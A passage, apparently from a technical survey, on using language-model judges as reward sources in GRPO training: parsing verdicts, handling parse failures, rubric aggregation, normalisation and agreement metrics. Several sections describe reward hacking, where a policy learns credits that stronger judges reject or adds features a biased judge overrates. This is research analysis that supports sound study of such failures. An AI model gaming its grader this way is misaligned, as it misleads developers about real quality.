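The sixth rule checks that "correct" is not part of "incorrect", but as Laddha and colleagues describe it, it does not account for negation. If no earlier rule matched, "I cannot call this correct" would count as a verdict of correct. So would a reply that broke off at the length limit just after "let me check whether this step is correct". A developer who uses such a rule can log which rule produced each verdict and read a sample of those that came from the last one.

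For ratings from 1 to 5, the same software looks for a boxed number, a bold number, a number in double square brackets, and then a labelled score or a phrase such as "4 out of 5". If all of these fail, it takes the last whole number between 1 and 5. It ignores numbers outside the scale, unlike the clipping step above. The final fallback is still risky because, applied literally, it would read "I would give this a 4, despite 2 small errors" as a 2.

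The parser found a verdict in nearly every reply from the stronger judges. The table shows the share of readable replies and the accuracy for four of the 16 judges, with unreadable replies counted as wrong.

| Judge | Readable, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Readable, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94.0% | 43.2% | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.1% | 67.9% | 95.3% | 76.4% |
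| Qwen2.5-3B | 100.0% | 77.7% | 99.8% | 76.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100.0% | 89.6% | 100.0% | 87.2% |

A readable reply can still be wrong. Qwen2.5-3B, which Zhang, Li and colleagues used as a training judge, almost always gave a readable verdict, but it was wrong more than a fifth of the time. Parsing failures explain little of Llama-3.2-1B's poor result with ten tokens. Even if every unreadable reply had contained the right verdict, the model's accuracy would have been only about 49%.

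### How much the parser can change a result

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured the effect of the parser by applying different parsers to the same outputs. They asked 68 models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Each test paired a flawed function with its repaired version, and a model earned credit only if it flagged the first and cleared the second. The prompt required a first line reading "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". Extracting a tested model's verdict from its reply poses the same problem as extracting a reward judge's score.

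The researchers compared a fixed pattern search with three language models that read each judge's full answer and reported its verdict. For most judges the choice hardly mattered, and the median change in the share of pairs judged correctly was 0.001. It mattered much more for three judges that often gave their verdicts in another format.

| Output | Strict pattern | More tolerant reading |
|---|---|---|
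| Formatting marks around the verdict (14.1% of functions missed) | 0.083 | 0.114, with a pattern that allows the marks |
| "Correct Answer: vulnerable" in place of the verdict line (27% of functions) | 0.07 | 0.12, with a language model |
| No verdict line (19% of samples) | 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.20, with a language model |

These gains of 0.03 to 0.10 are large for this test. The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk accessed through commercial interfaces scored between 0.08 and 0.25 on the same set of pairs, so a formatting habit could raise a model above several others.

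A second language model used as the parser may also substitute its own verdict for the one in the text. One modified model called both functions vulnerable in 99% of pairs, which gave it a score of 0.006. The language models that parsed its answers matched its stated verdict only 63% to 66% of the time, which raised its score to between 0.16 and 0.18. GPT-5.2's score instead fell from 0.111 to 0.064, because GPT-OSS-120B often reported "vulnerable" where GPT-5.2 had written "not vulnerable".

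Language models also rarely report that a verdict is missing. Each of the three returned a verdict for all but 0.2% to 0.3% of about 5,200 samples that had no verdict line. Some of those samples may have made the verdict clear in other words. However, when Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 86 empty outputs to Grok 4.3, it returned "not vulnerable" for all of them. A pattern search would have correctly reported 86 failures.

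### The word "correct" inside "incorrect"

A small coding error can reverse every negative verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear. In an early run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the software counted 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect or unclear.

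Aamir and Bin Adil knew that a count of zero incorrect verdicts was impossible, because they had read transcripts in which the model gave wrong answers. The parser first checked whether the reply contained "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every incorrect verdict as correct. The researchers fixed this by testing for "INCORRECT" first and matching only whole words.

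The error was easy to correct because they had saved the model's answers and could grade them again. This took about 1,000 judge calls per model and a few minutes. An error like this would be harder to correct during reinforcement learning, since the policy would already have changed in response to the wrong rewards. With true-or-false grades, nearly every response would receive full marks, so the average reward on the developer's chart would look excellent. But the responses within most groups would have equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

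Matching whole words can still give the wrong result when a text mentions an answer only to reject it. Before using a judge, Aamir and Bin Adil graded the trivia answers by searching each reply for the known correct answer. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" passed that test when the right answer was Mars, although the model had just abandoned it. Switching to the judge raised the measured rate of abandoned answers by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. A judge's explanation can likewise mention a verdict and then reject it, which is one reason to ask for the verdict in a separate field.

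### Why replies have no readable verdict

Many parse failures come from replies that stop too early. In a pilot study, Ayyagari asked two judges to compare pairs of responses to 80 prompts, ten times each, and give their verdicts in ordinary text. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The failed replies ran past the 4,096-token limit, so the software cut them off before the verdict. An explanation for this task usually takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari attributes the long replies to a known fault in which a model keeps repeating the same text, and traces the fault to an unusually small reasoning allowance of 128 tokens. The 24% therefore comes from one configuration and is weak evidence of how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaves in normal use.

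Switching to a schema reduced the failures to about zero. The reason is not obvious, because a model that repeats itself inside the explanation field would still reach the limit. Ayyagari suggests that the schema also makes the repetition less likely to start.

A reasoning model that is working normally can still reach its token limit before it gives a verdict. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens, 19.3% of its outputs had no verdict line. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still lacked a verdict in 11.0% of outputs at 4,096 tokens. In the *SLMJURY* tests, models that always reason first, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, could not be run in the ten-token setting because they would have used up the limit before reaching a verdict.

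### What to do after a parse failure

When the parser finds no verdict, the developer has to decide what happens to the reward. This table gives real examples of the five common policies, but only *RECURSE* is a training system.

| Policy | Example |
|---|---|
| Score zero | *SLMJURY* counts an unreadable correctness verdict as wrong |
| Drop the item | *SLMJURY* leaves unreadable ratings out of its averages and reports how many there were |
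| Retry | OpenAI's grading code for HealthBench repeats the call until it gets true or false |
| Mask the sample | *RECURSE* leaves malformed outputs out of the group calculation |
| Record separately | Cichoń and Dmitruk count missing verdicts as their own outcome |

Giving a response zero when the judge's reply is unreadable is simple, but in GRPO it can badly distort the advantages. Suppose a judge gives all eight responses in a group 0.8, but one of its replies is unreadable. With a zero for that response, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.265. The other seven responses get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, although the judge scored them all equally. If the developer masks the response or a retry succeeds, all the remaining rewards are equal and the policy correctly learns nothing from the group.

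A milder penalty would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is lower, the eighth response always gets −2.65, so a fallback score of 0.5, or even 0.7, has practically the same effect as a zero.

The damage also spreads when the responses differ in quality. In the next example, the judge's reply about the best response is unreadable.

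| Judge's grade | Advantage with all replies readable | Best response scored zero | Best response masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.63 | −2.43 | none |
| 0.8 (two responses) | +0.82 | +0.88 | +1.25 |
| 0.7 (two responses) | 0 | +0.46 | +0.28 |
| 0.6 (two responses) | −0.82 | +0.05 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | −0.36 | −1.66 |

If the best response receives a zero, training discourages it more strongly than any other and slightly reinforces the two that scored 0.6. Masking it discards the information about that response but keeps the other seven in a sensible order.

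If each judge call fails independently 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight responses contain at least one failure. With a 24% failure rate, 89% of groups do. If the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, eight responses with 7.5 criteria each require 60 calls, and even a 1% failure rate leaves at least one failure in about 45% of groups.

Dropping an unreadable verdict works well for an average over thousands of grades but can distort a single rubric score. Suppose a response meets four of five equally weighted criteria, so its reward should be 0.8. If the verdict on the unmet criterion is unreadable and the software drops it, the reward becomes 4/4, or 1.0. If the dropped criterion concerned a dangerous dose, the policy would receive full marks for a harmful answer.

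Retrying avoids both problems when the failure was random. The HealthBench code removes any code fence, reads the JSON and calls the grader again if the verdict field is not a valid true or false. But some failures persist. In Ayyagari's pilot, one comparison failed in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A training system therefore needs a maximum number of retries and a policy for replies that still fail. Retrying with a higher token limit or a schema is also more likely to work than repeating the same call.

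Masking is safest when failures are unrelated to the quality of the response, which is hard to guarantee. Ayyagari found no identifiable type of prompt behind the failures, but they were not evenly spread. Most comparisons had at least nine usable verdicts out of ten, so with an overall failure rate of 24%, the rest must have lost well over a third of theirs. If a judge fails mainly on long or difficult responses, masking the failures leaves the policy with little feedback on those responses.

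Recording failures separately lets the developer see the problem and can be combined with any of the other policies, but it doesn't supply a reward. Ayyagari also set a rule to stop a run if more than 1% of the verdicts were unreadable, and lowered the limit to 0.5% after the first run. A similar rule could pause a training run before the failures affect many updates.

### Format errors by the policy

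Sometimes the policy, rather than the judge, breaks the required format. A format gate checks the policy's response and sets the reward to zero, or subtracts a penalty, if the response lacks the required structure. For instance, a program might check that the response is valid JSON before sending it to the judge. The large negative advantage from a zero is useful here because the policy caused the error and can learn to avoid it.

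*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) masks malformed outputs instead. It trains a model to act as a judge, so the policy's output is a list of yes-or-no verdicts with reasons. A copy of the same model then scores the quality of those reasons from 0 to 4. Well-formed outputs receive this score as their reward, and the algorithm leaves malformed ones out when it calculates advantages. A formatting error therefore cannot distort the comparison between the other outputs, but the policy also gets no direct penalty for making one. This probably works best with a starting model that already follows the format most of the time.

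Cichoń and Dmitruk's strict pattern missed 14.1% of one model's answers because of formatting marks around the verdict. If used as a gate during training, it would have given all of those answers zero, whatever their content.

Developers need to handle unreadable replies from the judge and malformed responses from the policy as separate errors in their code. If both receive a reward of zero, training may push the policy away from anything that makes the judge fail. For example, if the judge runs out of space on long responses, the policy could learn to write shorter ones even when the longer ones were better.

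### Parse failures that look like disagreement

Two judges that agree can seem to disagree if their replies are unreadable at different rates. Suppose both judges give the same verdict on every criterion, and that verdict is yes 70% of the time. The software can read all of the first judge's replies, but it can't read 24% of the second judge's and counts those as no. The second judge then appears to say yes only 53% of the time. The two seem to disagree on 17% of criteria, and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, falls from 1 to about 0.66. A researcher who saw only the final scores would probably conclude that the second judge was stricter.

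The same effect can hide an improvement. In the *SLMJURY* results, a longer token limit raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 67.9% to 76.4%, a gain of 8.5 points, even though the share of readable replies fell. Among readable replies alone, accuracy rose from about 69% to 80%, a gain of nearly 11 points. Accuracy over all replies measures how well the whole system works, while accuracy over readable replies measures how well the model judges when it gives an answer. Comparing judges requires both figures and each judge's failure rate.

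### The expected score

A written score discards information about how close the judge came to choosing another one. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The expected score uses these probabilities to average over the whole scale:

expected score = sum over all scores s of (s × probability of s).

The probabilities must first be rescaled so that those of the permitted scores add up to 1. Suppose a judge rates two responses from 1 to 5 and assigns these probabilities, with nothing on 1 or 2:

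| Response | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |

A parser that reads the most likely score gives both responses a 4. The expected score is higher for A, so the pair gives the policy a training signal.

*G-Eval* (2023), a method for grading text with GPT models, popularised this approach for evaluation. The paper reports that a judge often gives the same whole number to many different texts. Lee and colleagues' direct-RLAIF used an expected score, converted to a range from −1 to 1, as the reward. For yes-or-no questions, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

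The extra detail is useful only if the probabilities carry information. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried the yes-or-no version on six open models, asking whether a function contained a security flaw and reading the probabilities without letting the model write anything. They checked how often the flawed function scored higher than its repaired version, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities ranked 45% to 55% of pairs correctly, and the models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, counting ties as half. Qwen3-14B reasoned before writing its verdict and reached 57% that way, but only 45% with the probabilities, so the finer scale did not make up for the missing reasoning on a task this hard.

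If the probabilities are read after the reasoning, the judge has often already named its score, so nearly all the probability falls on that number and the expected score adds little information. If the expected scores in a group differ only in the second decimal place, GRPO also turns those differences into full-sized advantages when it divides by the standard deviation, whether they reflect quality or noise.

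Scores on a scale that goes up to 10 can be misread because some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0". Software that reads only the first token would count the probability of a 10 as the probability of a 1, and the best responses would get some of the lowest scores. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this.

Some providers reveal no token probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens. The developer can then estimate the expected score by sampling the judge's reply several times and averaging the scores, as *G-Eval* did with 20 samples from GPT-4. The temperature must be above zero, because at zero the judge would give mostly the same score each time.

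Sampling scores adds noise, and averaging samples to reduce it takes more judge replies. With one sampled score for each response in the example above, A scores higher only 39% of the time, the two tie 47% of the time, and B scores higher 14% of the time. Averaging 20 samples for each response still puts B ahead about 4% of the time. For a group of eight responses with 7.5 criteria each, 20 samples per criterion would require 1,200 judge replies instead of 60.

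## From verdicts to a training signal

The software combines the parsed verdicts for all the criteria into one reward. The training algorithm then compares that reward with the rewards of other responses. Both steps are simple arithmetic, but they determine which of the judge's errors affect the policy.

### Combining weighted verdicts

Most systems add up the weights of the criteria that a response meets and divide by a total, which puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. They differ in how they treat negative criteria, which describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a response credit for every fault it avoids:

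credit formula: reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights,

where every weight counts as a positive number. Zhang, Li and colleagues subtract the faults that a response commits:

subtraction formula: reward = (weights of positive criteria met − weights of faults committed) / sum of positive weights.

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with weight −4. Response C in the table meets the first and third criteria and commits the fault. It scores 7/14, or 0.50, with the credit formula and 3/10, or 0.30, with the subtraction formula.

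| Response | Positive criteria met | Fault | Credit formula | Subtraction formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | Avoided | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| B | First and third | Avoided | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| C | First and third | Committed | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D | Third | Avoided | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Blank | None | Avoided | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Worst case | None | Committed | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The credit formula gives a blank response 0.29 for avoiding a fault that a blank response can't contain. Even so, the credit and subtraction formulas produce the same GRPO advantages, because these depend only on the order and relative spacing of the rewards. For every response to this prompt, the credit reward equals (10 × subtraction reward + 4) / 14, which leaves both unchanged.

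Clipping can break this equivalence. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) clips rewards to the range from 0 to 1 as a safeguard against malformed scores. Its weights are never negative, so clipping should rarely change a reward. But with the subtraction formula, clipping would raise the worst case from −0.40 to 0, the same reward as the blank response, and the policy could no longer learn from that pair that the fault is bad.

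The weights also determine how much good content can make up for a fault. C has the fault but still ranks above D, which would be a poor result if the fault were a dangerous dose. A weight of −6 for the fault would lower C to 0.10 and put it below D. Different sets of verdicts can also give the same total. A response that meets only the second criterion and does not have the fault scores 0.30, the same as C.

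### Which errors survive group normalisation

The next table shows the advantages that GRPO gives responses A to D, using the subtraction formula and six different judges.

| Judge | Rewards of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |
| Takes 0.1 off every reward | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |
| Halves every reward | 0.4, 0.35, 0.15, 0.1 | +1.18, +0.78, −0.78, −1.18 |
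| Finds the fault in B instead of C | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | +1.18, −0.78, +0.78, −1.18 |
| Accepts every positive criterion, still finds the fault | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 1.0 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
| Accepts every positive criterion, misses the fault | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any constant offset, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any positive rescaling. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, confirmed this on saved groups of responses: transformations such as doubling every reward and adding 1 left the updates unchanged apart from tiny numerical differences. Two judges can therefore give very different average scores and still train the policy the same way.

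The judge that confuses B with C does more harm, because training reinforces the response with the fault and discourages the one without it. A developer who monitored only the average reward would not notice the error, since that average is exactly the same as the accurate judge's.

The lenient judges lose information because rewards are capped at 1.0. When a judge marks every positive criterion as met, D ties with A and B, and training reinforces D even though it meets only one criterion. If the judge also misses the fault, every response gets a reward of 1.0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

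A judge can also rank responses correctly but distort the gaps between their rewards. If it returned the square of each accurate reward, A's advantage would rise to +1.27 and B's would fall to +0.68. Training on ranks would remove this effect, but it would also discard information about how much better one response is than another. *GOPO* (2026) uses ranked rewards and reports reaching GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps on two open-ended tasks, but at that point a GPT-5 judge preferred GOPO's outputs only slightly more than half the time.

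### Training without the standard deviation

Some variants of GRPO subtract the group mean but skip the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the change Dr. GRPO makes. The accurate judge's advantages would then be +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Subtracting the mean still removes a constant offset, but a judge that halves every reward now halves the update.

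This matters most when the scale differs between prompts. If a judge uses only half the scale on medical questions and all of it on science questions, the medical questions will have half as much influence as they should. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch doesn't correct the imbalance. *ViRA* (2026) shows that batch scaling cancels a rescaling that applies equally to every prompt, whereas GRPO's group scaling cancels a separate one for each prompt. The two aggregation formulas also stop being equivalent, since the fault lowers the score by 0.29 with the credit formula and 0.40 with the subtraction formula.

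The division can magnify noise, which is the reason to skip it. Suppose four responses are equally good, and small random errors give them rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. GRPO assigns the highest an advantage of +1.41, more than A received for being clearly better than C and D. Without the division, the advantage would be +0.01. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division preserves only the sign of the difference, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as 0.51 and 0.50.

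*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. The second result makes sense because, with eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of any group with mixed results lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can't magnify one group much more than another.

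Fractional rewards have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend films in reply to Reddit requests, with rewards based on the titles that Reddit users had suggested. If the reward is the share of users who named a title, one vote out of 40 can produce the same advantage as 40 out of 40 when every other response in the group scores zero. One training run with this kind of reward became unstable, but another that controlled response length worked well, so the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

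Comparing raw rewards across prompts also removes the protection against offsets. Suppose a judge grades medical responses 0.2 lower than equally good science responses, and the algorithm subtracts one mean for the whole batch. If the medical rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and the science rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the batch mean is 0.6. The better medical response then gets no reinforcement, while the equally good science response gets +0.2. A fixed threshold, such as training only on responses above 0.7, has the same weakness.

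### Preference labels from pairs

Lee and colleagues labeled pairs of responses for canonical RLAIF by ending the judge's prompt where the next token should be "1" or "2", the number of the better response. They then took the probability of each token and rescaled the two to sum to 1.

Suppose response A comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Because a judge may favour one position, Lee and colleagues repeated the call with the order reversed and averaged the results. If A gets 0.6 in the second call, the average is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A judge that always gave 0.8 to whichever response came first would produce an average of 0.5 for each, which correctly indicates no preference. To let the judge reason before choosing, they first asked it for an explanation, then added that to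 the prompt and read the probabilities.

The result, [0.7, 0.3], is a soft label. A hard label would be [1, 0]. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model with a cross-entropy loss, which for this pair is

loss = −0.7 × log(p) − 0.3 × log(1 − p),

where p is the reward model's probability that A is better. The loss is smallest when p is 0.7. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a close decision pushes the reward model as strongly as an obvious one.

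Soft labels work well only if the judge's probabilities reflect its accuracy. In Anthropic's original Constitutional AI experiments, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones when the feedback model answered immediately. When the model reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the team clamped them, or limited them to a fixed range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Unclamped labels led the policy to write more extreme responses.

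Clamping at 60% turns a label of 0.99 into 0.60 and reduces the target reward gap from about 4.6 to 0.4. It also makes labels of 0.65 and 0.99 identical, so the reward model can no longer learn which decisions were close. The team judged the benefit by reading outputs, and the best range may well differ for other judges.

### Win rates within a group

A judge can also compare responses directly during GRPO training. Liu and colleagues compared every response with every other response in its group and used the share of comparisons it won as its reward:

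reward of response i = number of other responses it beats / (group size − 1).

If the judge orders A to D correctly, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The gap between B and C now equals the gap between A and B, although C has a fault and B is only slightly worse than A. The method can also produce ties if the judge is inconsistent and ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

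Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. Because the average never changes, the training reward cannot show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's outputs with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

A judge that compares responses can distinguish between ones it would give the same score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of situations in a reinforcement learning task, and the researchers checked the judgments against the rewards that followed. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied, but only 2.7% tied when it ranked the descriptions. Both judges were also more accurate when ranking than when scoring.

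The disadvantage of comparing every pair is that the computation grows quickly with group size. A group of G responses contains G × (G − 1) / 2 pairs, or 28 comparisons for eight responses, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64. Checking both orders doubles these numbers. Liu and colleagues report that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments.

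*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reduces the number of calls by showing the judge several responses at a time and advancing the winners to the next round. It compares the methods on long answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Not stated here | Not stated here | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
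| Tournament | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |

The tournament saves only a quarter of the calls at this group size, but it saves more with larger groups because its number of calls grows in proportion to the number of responses.

### Random noise and systematic error

Every reward contains some error, and the effect of that error on training depends on whether it follows a pattern. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the random part by treating the measured gap between a response's reward and the group mean as the true gap, plus the error in that response's reward, minus the group's average error.

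In the group above, B is 0.2 better than the mean. If each reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, B gets an advantage with the correct sign about 88% of the time, compared with about 99% if the standard deviation is 0.1. Errors can reverse the update from a single group. Huang and colleagues scored the same groups twice with the same grader and calculated the update from each set of scores. The two updates pointed in opposing directions in 3.5% of the groups that their filter accepted for training and 11.8% of those it rejected.

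Rubrics reduce some of this noise because errors on separate criteria partly cancel. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the benefit depends on the weights. With equal weights, averaging ten criteria divides the variance of the error by ten. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 divide it by only about 2.6, because the largest criterion dominates the total. Errors cancel this way only if they are independent, and a judge that misunderstands a response may get several criteria wrong at once.

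Training averages the remaining noise over many responses. Each update in Bhattarai and colleagues' main run used 2,048 responses, 32 for each of 64 prompts. Random errors push the policy in different directions, so they mostly cancel over many updates, while real differences in quality keep pushing it the same way.

Noise still slows training. In the film recommendation experiments, the usual method scored each list of titles against one Reddit user's suggestions. Li and colleagues found that the choice of user accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. They prove that averaging over users leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces its variance, as long as the scale of the advantages is fixed. Their practical method, which gives credit for a title that any of the users suggested, matched the usual method's 2,000-step result in 25% to 53% of the steps. At 2,000 steps, it led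 by about 1.5 points for three model sizes. When training continued until both methods stopped improving, the lead shrank to 0.1 to 0.8 points. This suggests that the noise mainly slowed training rather than lowering the final score, although the new reward also changed what counted as a good answer.

Even a judge with a high error rate can give a useful signal on average. Suppose it gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the response. The expected rewards of A to D become 0.70, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.22, which are the correct rewards compressed into a narrower range. If it instead misses half of all faults at random, the expected reward changes as if the fault's weight had been reduced from −4 to −2.

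The more serious errors depend on something the policy can change. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to any response that ends with a confident summary, and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If we compare one response that has a summary with one that doesn't, the random error in the difference is about 0.28, so the bias is hard to detect. If we compare the averages of 400 responses of each kind, the random error falls to 0.014, but the bias is still 0.05. The same averaging that helps the policy learn real quality also helps it learn to add the summary. Calling the judge several times and averaging its scores would reduce the noise but not the bias.

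As the policy learns which responses the judge overrates, it produces more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later.

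## How scores change with the judge model and the way it is served

Mahmoud and colleagues considered seven judges for their training runs, including GPT-4o-mini. The seven disagreed widely when given the same responses and rubrics, and the weakest erred mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. A judge's verdicts can also change when the model, prompt and response stay the same, because the software and hardware that run the model affect its output.

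### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judges disagree about which responses to reject. If each judge rejects one response in ten, and they never reject the same one, they still agree on 80% of responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

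The expected agreement depends on how often each judge gives each verdict. Both judges in the example accept 90% of responses, so two independent judges with that acceptance rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items:

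tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.64 between two judges means they order about five of the pairs differently. Kendall's W measures agreement among several judges and runs from 0 to 1.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing grades, and it can treat a 4 versus a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 versus a 5.

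These measures can give very different pictures of the same grades:

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The two columns of scores differ by a constant. Their correlation and Kendall's tau are both 1, but percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.71 if disagreement is measured as the squared difference between scores. GRPO would calculate the same advantages from either column, because the constant cancels when it subtracts the group's mean score.

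Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judge's Verdict* that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. In their example, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with human graders but a kappa of only 0.45. They tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also graded against a reference answer. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade, but only 27 of those agreed with individual graders about as well as, or better than, the graders agreed with each other. The average kappa between two human graders was 0.801.

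That second test makes sense for a judge whose scores people will read directly. When the scores are used for GRPO, a judge can fail the test merely for being strict. The tau between two judges within a group of responses would be more useful, but comparisons of judge models usually report agreement on single verdicts or on rankings of whole systems.

### Agreement on single criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their candidates on responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The reference was the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, "accepted" is the share of all criteria that the judge accepted but the panel rejected, and "rejected" is the share that the judge rejected but the panel accepted.

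| Judge | Agreed: medical | Agreed: science | Accepted: medical | Accepted: science | Rejected: medical | Rejected: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
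| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The agreement figures make the weaker judges look better than they are. In a separate analysis, the untrained policy met roughly 30% of its criteria by weight. If the same holds for these medical responses, a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would be useless for training but would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B does. On this assumption, kappa is about 0.83 for GPT-5, 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model would accept just over half of all unmet criteria, GPT-4o-mini about 15% and GPT-5 about 6%.

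A judge's strictness can also depend on the subject. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts more often than it wrongly rejects, by 3.5 percentage points on medical prompts and 15.4 points on science prompts. This difference would affect the policy if the training algorithm compared raw rewards across subjects.

The panel is a good but imperfect reference. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against expert verdicts on answers from older GPT-4 models, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones.

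| Judge | Medical experts | Science experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

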